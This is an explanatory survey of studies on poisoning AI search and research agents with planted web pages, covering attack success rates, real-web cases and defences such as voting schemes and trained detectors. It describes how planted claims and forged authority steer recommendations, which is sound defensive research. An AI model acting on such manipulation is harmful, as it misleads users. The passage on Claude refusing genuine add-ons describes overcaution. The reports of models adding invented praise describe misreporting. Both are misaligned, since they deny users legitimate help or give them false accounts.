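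One altered page might do more damage in other categories, because electronics and appliances were among the hardest to manipulate. With three altered pages, the average success rate was 22.8% for phones and computers and 81.7% for restaurants and other dining. Luo and Chen also asked models to name brands without giving them any pages. Attacks worked less often in categories where the models named the same real brands (correlation −0.65).

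A good memory reduces a model's need to search and also protects it against planted pages. A system that searches when memory falls short therefore relies on the web for the questions where the model has the least knowledge to check a planted page against.

The models sometimes made the false claim more convincing than the page had. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented brand and said that online communities praised it, though this praise appeared in none of the altered pages. Answers that recommended invented brands contained 1.5 to 11 times as many phrases about popularity and reputation as answers that didn't.

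### Promoting a real business

A hotel owner is more likely to want a better ranking for a real hotel than to invent a new one. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing one web page could raise a real business's ranking in answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They used four requests for a shortlist of restaurants, hotels or tours in a named city. For each request, they saved the pages the model had found and chose one that mentioned the business they wanted to promote. Sonnet 5 edited that page in every trial, even when it was also the model being tested. It revised the page up to 20 times and received the new ranking after each revision.

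The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but in none of the 160 runs with unaltered pages. When the researchers tried the 62 successful pages again in new conversations, the business came first 80.5% of the time overall (93.6% with Haiku and 58.3% with Sonnet).

The headline rate of 50% is somewhat inflated, because 32 of the 124 trials used only methods selected for their success in the other 92. The rate in those 92 was 43.5%. Most successes took more than one attempt, and only 9.7% of all 124 trials succeeded on the first. In the 92 trials, no first attempt made Sonnet put the business first, but 26% of trials succeeded within 20 attempts. For Haiku, the rate rose from 13% on the first attempt to 61% within 20.

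As in SearchGEO, claims worked better than instructions. When the altered text was visible on the page, the business came first in 10 of 12 trials with claims about it and in 2 of 12 with instructions. Sonnet sometimes recognised the instructions and named the page that contained them, but it was less likely to question false claims.

### Does the page reach the model?

The success rates in all these tests apply only when the manipulated page reaches the model. In SearchGEO, the first search always returned the planted entries, and the other two tests of product and business recommendations gave the models saved pages. If a search engine returned planted pages for 5% of relevant requests, a model with an attack success rate of 31.4% would make a manipulated recommendation in about 1.6% of all relevant requests.

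A manipulator can sometimes get past the search engine easily by altering a page that already ranks well. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that research agents answering many questions about a topic often retrieve the same pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which the public can write or edit. In simulations with three open research systems, the agents retrieved a page with about 13 altered words in 57–76% of runs and cited it in 38–51% of reports. The researchers examined which pages OpenAI's and Google's research products retrieve and cite, but did not attack those products.

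That gap is typical. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and found none that tested a poisoning attack from start to finish on a commercial product.

Ordinary bad pages seem to change relatively few answers. *SafeSearch* (2025) compared an agent's yes-or-no answers with and without Google search. Search changed the answer in 46 of 1,000 cases, usually making the agent more accepting of a risky treatment after it had read unreliable sources such as personal blogs. Nobody had planted those pages for the test, so the result doesn't show what a determined manipulator could do.

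### Cases from the real web

In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested whether one page could change what commercial assistants tell people. The page, on a personal website with little traffic, described an invented hot-dog-eating contest among technology journalists (Germain, interviewed in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*). When people then asked ChatGPT and Google's AI, both said that Germain was the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists (Germain, in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*).

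No one else had written about this contest, so the models had no memory of it and no other pages to compare. The test shows that an assistant can repeat a claim from a single obscure page when nothing contradicts it. One demonstration doesn't show how often this works, or whether one page could change the answer to a question about a well-documented fact.

Bi and colleagues describe a Chinese investigative television programme that, in March 2026, invented a fitness tracker and spread false reviews, rankings and user testimonials about it online. Several chatbots then listed the tracker among their top recommendations. According to Luo and Chen, the programme also exposed businesses that sell this kind of promotion.

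Propaganda offers evidence on a larger scale. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares how ten chatbots answered questions about false stories in the news before and after live web search became common. The first two rows below are NewsGuard's figures, and the last two are derived from them.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
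| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of questions answered | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search, which led chatbots to unreliable pages, some of them planted by propagandists. But Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers also made the chatbots decline less often that year. If the chatbots had answered every question in 2024, with the same error rate as on the ones they did answer, they would have repeated 26% of the false claims, which would account for about half of the increase. The rest could come from web search, from harder questions among those the chatbots used to decline, or from differences between the stories in each audit.

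The chatbots also corrected more false claims in 2025, and the combined share of false claims and non-answers fell from 49% to 35% (NewsGuard, 2025). Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than none. With the expected-value rule's points (1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for none), the average score fell from 0.15 to −0.05.

A single month's result is also weak evidence of a trend. In NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), 11 chatbots repeated only 20% of the false claims, barely more than in August 2024. The combined failure rate was 25% in July 2025, down from 40% in June.

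Results for individual chatbots make web search a less convincing explanation. The Decoder reports that Perplexity corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated almost half of them in August 2025. Perplexity already searched the web in 2024, so adopting search can't explain its decline. Claude repeated 10% and Gemini about 17% in August 2025, although chatbots with web access can run into the same propaganda. NewsGuard sells data for making AI models more reliable, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

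Chatbots did better in the later test by NPR and NewsGuard. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots with web access corrected about three-quarters of the false claims in 30 questions, which were based on 15 stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to correct a claim than when it succeeded. NPR also cites a working paper that found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. The hot-dog contest was an extreme case because the only source was false.

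### Can an outsider influence the decision to search?

None of these studies shows an outsider influencing a model's first decision to search. The model makes that decision before reading any results, so a planted page can't affect it unless the text has already reached the model another way, such as through its training data or an earlier search in the same conversation.

Later decisions are easier to influence because the model bases them on what it has just read. In *KidnapRAG* (2026), planted documents redirected an agent's follow-up searches towards more planted material. The attack succeeded less often without the document that started the diversion.

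In 3,520 simulated research runs, Luo and colleagues tested planted pages that contained no instructions but introduced an invented measure for comparing products. The manipulator's product became the top choice in 16–28% of the reports. With the same number of planted pages or other resources, ordinary promotional text and planted instructions had almost no effect. Only nine of the 34 studies they reviewed dealt with how an agent plans its research, so the evidence on this kind of influence is still thin.

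Outsiders may also be able to make an agent search for longer. *DeepStress* (2026) found that GPT-based agents generally ran more searches when they were given worse documents, especially at high reasoning effort. Most specialised open models searched little whatever the documents' quality. The retrieval software itself poses a similar risk. In the systems that *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) examines, the agent decides when to stop searching based on evidence that a compromised retriever can supply.

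Agents can also stop searching too soon without outside pressure. When the agents tested by Bi and colleagues came across the invented brand under ordinary instructions, they looked up and opened independent evidence about it only about 2% of the time. The rate was about the same whether claims were bare assertions or came with apparent supporting evidence.

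## What protects against manipulated sources?

Manipulated pages lower the chance that a search leads to a right answer, so they can change whether a model should search. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search. With the points used for the expected-value rule (1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and −0.1 for a search), it should search. But if one search in ten ends with the model repeating a planted falsehood, its accuracy after a search falls to 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%, and the 0.1-point deduction for searching makes memory the better choice.

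| Action | Chance of being right | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 85% | 0.55 |
| Search, no manipulation | 95% | **0.75** |
| Search, one in ten manipulated | 85.5% | 0.47 |

Searching is still half a point more accurate than memory, but that gain is too small to justify the search. Memory becomes the better choice once manipulation succeeds in about 7% of searches. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3 Flash recommended the invented brand in 31.4% of manipulated cases, so planted pages would have to appear in about 22% of its searches to reach that 7%.

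Manipulation is less likely to change whether the model should search when the model knows little. If the model is right 40% of the time from memory and 83% of the time after a search, the same manipulation lowers its accuracy after a search to 74.7%. Searching then scores 0.14, which is still better than declining (0) or answering from memory (−0.80).

A defence can make searching worthwhile again if it doesn't discard too much good evidence. In the first example, if a defence halved the number of successful manipulations, searching would still be better than memory only if the defence lowered accuracy on the other searches by less than about two points.

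### Warning the model

The easiest defence is to instruct the model to be suspicious. Chen and colleagues tested such an instruction on three of the SearchGEO models. It drew on advice from the software security organisation OWASP and told the models to scrutinise sources, compare them with one another and look for planted instructions. The researchers separately tested the same models inside OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI assistants, with almost unchanged default settings. The table gives attack success rates. The last two columns cover only cases with one planted page that looked authoritative.

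| Model | No defence | Warning prompt | OpenClaw | Forged authority, no defence | Forged authority, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

The warning helped all three models, but between a third and four-fifths of the attacks that worked without it still succeeded. The OpenClaw framework helped two models but made Gemini twice as likely to trust a forged authority. Chen and colleagues did not work out which part of the framework caused this, so a developer can't assume that a setup that protects one model will protect another.

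Luo and Chen found that a warning can make models more likely to recommend an invented brand. When they told 12 models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give weight to agreement between sources, the share of answers that recommended the invented brand rose by 10.5 percentage points on average. It rose by 24 points for the six closed models and fell by about 3 for the six open ones. For Gemini 3 Flash it rose by at least 30 points, although a warning had helped the same model in SearchGEO.

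Luo and Chen suggest the warning makes a model consider a brand it would otherwise have ignored. The increase was largest for smartphones (32 points), where models have learned about many real brands and would usually have recommended one. The advice about agreement may also have backfired, because the researchers had altered three of the ten pages.

Models can also follow a warning without changing their answer. When Bi and colleagues gave ten models a prompt urging caution, they more often looked for independent evidence about the invented brand and opened a genuine page. But a model that had already treated the brand as a candidate rarely dropped it after checking.

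### Restricting the sites

A developer can also stop some pages from reaching the model. Anthropic lets developers give Claude's search tool a list of permitted sites or a list of blocked ones, but not both. An entry can cover a whole site or one part of it, such as its blog. A permitted list keeps out a site that a manipulator set up yesterday, while a blocked list works only once someone has discovered the site. But a permitted list also keeps the model from finding an answer that appears only on a site the developer didn't think of.

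A permitted site can still carry a manipulator's text if the public can post there. In Luo and Chen's mostly Chinese searches, at least 23% of the pages came from forums, blog platforms and similar sites where any account holder can publish. These sites supplied at least 52% of the top results, and 74% of the searches returned at least one such page in the top three. Search engines rank these pages partly by the site's reputation, even though the site's owner never approved the text.

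Luo and Chen tried a milder measure that keeps every page but puts those from news organisations and brands first, shops next, and pages written by the public last. For six open models, this lowered the share of answers that recommended the invented brand from 50.4% to 42.1%. Every model improved, and the method removed no genuine products, but about five-sixths of the false recommendations remained. The test may understate the benefit because the researchers had altered the top three pages regardless of who published them, and a real manipulator would find it much harder to alter a newspaper's page than to post on a forum.

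### Checking that sources are independent

The simplest way to check whether agreeing pages are independent is to count the websites that make a claim, but Luo and colleagues warn that a manipulator with several sites can easily inflate that count.

Luo and Chen tested a version that allowed a recommendation only if the brand appeared on at least four of the ten retrieved pages. It blocked the invented brand in 90% of cases but rejected 63% of the legitimate recommendations, because good products often appear on only a few pages. A manipulator who controlled four pages instead of three could have met the threshold.

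Chen and colleagues argue that systems should trace where a claim came from and check whether pages that cite one another all depend on a single source, but they did not test these checks. They also point out that manipulation takes less work than defending against it, because the manipulator can publish a few pages once, while the defender has to examine the sources for every query.

Some manipulation contains no false fact to trace. For example, Luo and colleagues planted an invented product measure, and software that looks for planted instructions was largely ineffective against it. The researchers argue that a defence has to examine who proposed a measure and why it matters.

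### Answering from each document separately

When a model reads ten pages at once, one planted page can affect how it uses the other nine. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a method called RobustRAG:

1. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages.
2. The system extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword counts only once per answer, however often the answer repeats it.
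3. The model writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the passages again.

If one of ten passages names Mount Fuji as the world's highest mountain and the others support Everest, "Fuji" gets one vote. A second version combines the answers token by token, adding up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token.

When one of ten passages was planted, attacks on two models from 2023 succeeded in 37–100% of cases without the defence and in at most 15% with it. Xiang and colleagues also proved that for 26–38% of the short-answer questions, the answer would stay right whatever a manipulator wrote in that passage. Such a proof is valuable because a defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. However, the guarantee no longer held when half the passages were planted.

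Reducing each answer to keywords also loses information. With no attack, it lowered one model's quality score for short biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this loss by using the separate answers only to choose documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked documents. The main model then reads the chosen documents in full.

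The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini with ten retrieved documents. In the attack columns, one of the ten contained a planted instruction. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, and the last two give a quality score for biographies. The AstuteRAG method compares documents with the model's memory.

| Method | Questions, no attack | Questions, first document planted | Questions, last document planted | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, last document planted |
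|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6 | 31.2 | 41.0 | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| AstuteRAG | 59.0 | 58.0 | 55.4 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| RobustRAG | 60.4 | 57.6 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0 | 59.6 | 65.4 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost nothing when there was no attack, and it did best under attack in every column. But ten documents require ten draft answers and 45 comparisons before the model can write the final answer. The method also works better for questions with one right answer than for requests for a recommendation. Honest reviewers often prefer different hotels, so their pages may seem to contradict one another. Three planted pages that praise the same hotel could then form the largest consistent set.

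*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a third method, which compares combinations of passages instead of writing a separate answer for each document. It converts each combination into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations, and bases the answer on the combination at the cluster's centre. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, it answered 71% of the questions correctly and gave the manipulator's answer to 1%.

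The method requires more than half of the combinations to be free of planted text. If each combination is a pair, ten passages give 45 combinations. Two planted passages leave 28 of them clean, which is more than half, but three leave only 21. ReliabilityRAG's general guarantee assumes that a manipulator controls at most a fifth of the documents. The most successful attacks in SearchGEO replaced three results out of ten, which exceeds both limits.

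No form of voting helps when the planted page is the only relevant one, as with the invented hot-dog-eating contest. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that if planted passages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't find the right answer from the passages alone.

Splitting up the evidence can also change answers when there is no attack. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tests AI systems that forecast events from news articles, one of which is fake. One defence filters passages, and the other divides the retrieved articles among eight runs so that the fake one reaches only one run. The share of forecasts that the fake article reversed fell from 74% to 23% in one comparison and from 82% to 14% in another. On days without an attack, the defences changed 14–27% of the decisions, while running the system again changed 9–18%. Accuracy on those days did not measurably fall, so the added changes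 mostly reduced consistency.

### Comparing pages with memory

A model can also look for planted claims by comparing retrieved documents with what it already knows. AstuteRAG does this, and with GPT-4o-mini it kept nearly all of its accuracy on Natural Questions under attack. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, its accuracy fell from 62.2% to 9.0% when the first document was planted. The smaller model probably had less knowledge to compare the document with, though it may also have been more likely to follow the planted instruction.

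Tan and colleagues point out that such methods work worst when the model knows little about the subject. The methods can also reject a page that correctly reports a recent change.

The strictest filter Luo and Chen tested allowed a recommendation only if the same model could have named the brand without reading any pages. It removed the invented brand in 95% of cases but also discarded 68% of the legitimate recommendations. With such a filter, a model can use search to choose among brands it already knows, but not to find new ones to recommend.

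### Training on misleading documents

Many companies use guardrails, programs that screen a model's input or output for harmful content. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested whether guardrails catch false claims on ordinary-looking pages. For each of 247 questions, they took five web pages and rewrote one in two ways. Both versions had a clearer structure and a more authoritative style, but only one contained a false claim. A defence should block only the false version.

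Without a defence, the false page succeeded 55.7% of the time across three open models, counting an answer that hedged the claim as half a success. Two guardrails, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard 3, lowered that rate by 1.7 and 3.2 percentage points. They check for content such as threats or dangerous instructions, which a false claim about a product doesn't contain.

NVIDIA's NeMo guardrail checks whether the retrieved text supports the answer. This doesn't protect against falsehoods that come from the retrieved text itself. With one model, the guardrail blocked 3.2% of the answers based on manipulated pages and 4.9% of those based on unaltered pages. With another model, it blocked 98.4% of the answers based on unaltered pages.

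Zheng and colleagues then trained their own small detector to distinguish misleading rewrites from accurate ones. It lowered the attacks' success rate by 26.5 points, to about 29%, and barely changed the quality of the answers. The detector was trained on pages from Claude Sonnet 4.6 but worked even better on pages rewritten by GPT-5.5, so it had not just learned to recognise one model's style. However, the researchers have published the detector, so a manipulator could keep rewriting a page until it passed.

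Training a detector on attacks can make it flag too much legitimate content. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests how agents that operate websites handle pop-ups with planted instructions. After further training on these pop-ups, a detector cut successful attacks from 91.5% to 0% for one agent and from 87.0% to 0% for another, but its false alarms on legitimate notices rose from 1.1% to 38.9% and 76.7%. The detector from Zheng and colleagues may have avoided this because its training included accurate pages written in the same persuasive style as the false ones.

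*RAGuard* (2026) instead trains the retrieval software on examples, 30% of which include a poisoned passage. These passages contain invented statements, reversed facts or misleading reasoning. Reversed facts are probably the hardest to catch this way, because changing "true" to "false" barely affects how well a passage matches the question.

### When a model rejects the real thing

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by rejecting genuine products along with fake ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect score in the main SearchGEO test. Chen and colleagues then gave it ten requests for OpenClaw add-ons that could handle tasks such as payroll or trading. The search results were genuine, but Claude wrongly treated OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of the ten cases and gave no useful answer in any of them. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time.

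The researchers repeated the requests with three planted pages that praised an invented add-on. Claude rejected it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in all ten and supplied the command to install it. In a further test of 18 cases across OpenClaw and two similar systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 invented add-ons, GPT-5.5 accepted 16 and Claude accepted none. GPT-5.4-mini had almost never recommended an invented brand in the main test, so a model's resistance to one kind of planted page does not reliably predict its resistance to another.

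Claude's caution depended partly on the stakes. When the researchers changed four requests so that the add-on would only read information, such as flight prices, Claude no longer dismissed OpenClaw as illegitimate, though it still gave no useful answer to three. It also rejected no genuine products in small tests of another agent system and of ordinary developer tools. If Claude had little memory of OpenClaw, the name would have looked much like an invented brand, but the study did not separate familiarity from other causes.

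Whether wrongly accepting a source is worse than wrongly refusing one depends on how common manipulation is and how much harm it does. Suppose a genuine add-on earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a planted add-on loses 2. Accepting everything then scores better than refusing everything if fewer than a third of the cases are manipulated. If the planted add-on could empty a company's bank account and loses 50 points, the limit falls to about 2%. A model should therefore be much more cautious when it installs software than when it recommends a restaurant.

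### Helping users notice errors

If the model doesn't catch a false claim, the user is the last check, and users often miss such errors. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length. Some used an ordinary search engine, and others used a tool based on GPT-3.5 that answered from memory and gave no links.

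On four easy comparisons, people using the search engine and people using the AI tool both chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and those with the AI tool took about half as long. On the fifth, which included a car whose cargo space the model usually got wrong, accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the AI tool. Of the 51 people who used the AI tool, 30 asked only one question. Of those 30, 23 received a wrong answer, and all 23 made the wrong choice. The two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

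In a second experiment, 120 people used a similar tool based on GPT-3. For some of them, it highlighted a number in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, 26% chose correctly without highlighting, 53% with red highlights, and 58% when the tool also marked the more certain numbers in green. The highlights helped mainly by prompting people to ask again. Even with highlights, more than 40% chose wrongly.

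The researchers made the tool's errors coincide with low confidence. They gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one in the difficult comparison, so the warnings were probably more accurate than they would be in a real product.

The same highlighting would probably miss a planted claim, because a model that copies a number from a web page can give it a high probability even if the number is false. To warn users about manipulation, a tool would have to mark claims that rest on a single page, for example, or on text that anyone could have posted. Anthropic's search tool always attaches citations, so users can look for such signs themselves. But users who check only whether the linked page supports the answer won't catch a planted page, because it does support the answer.
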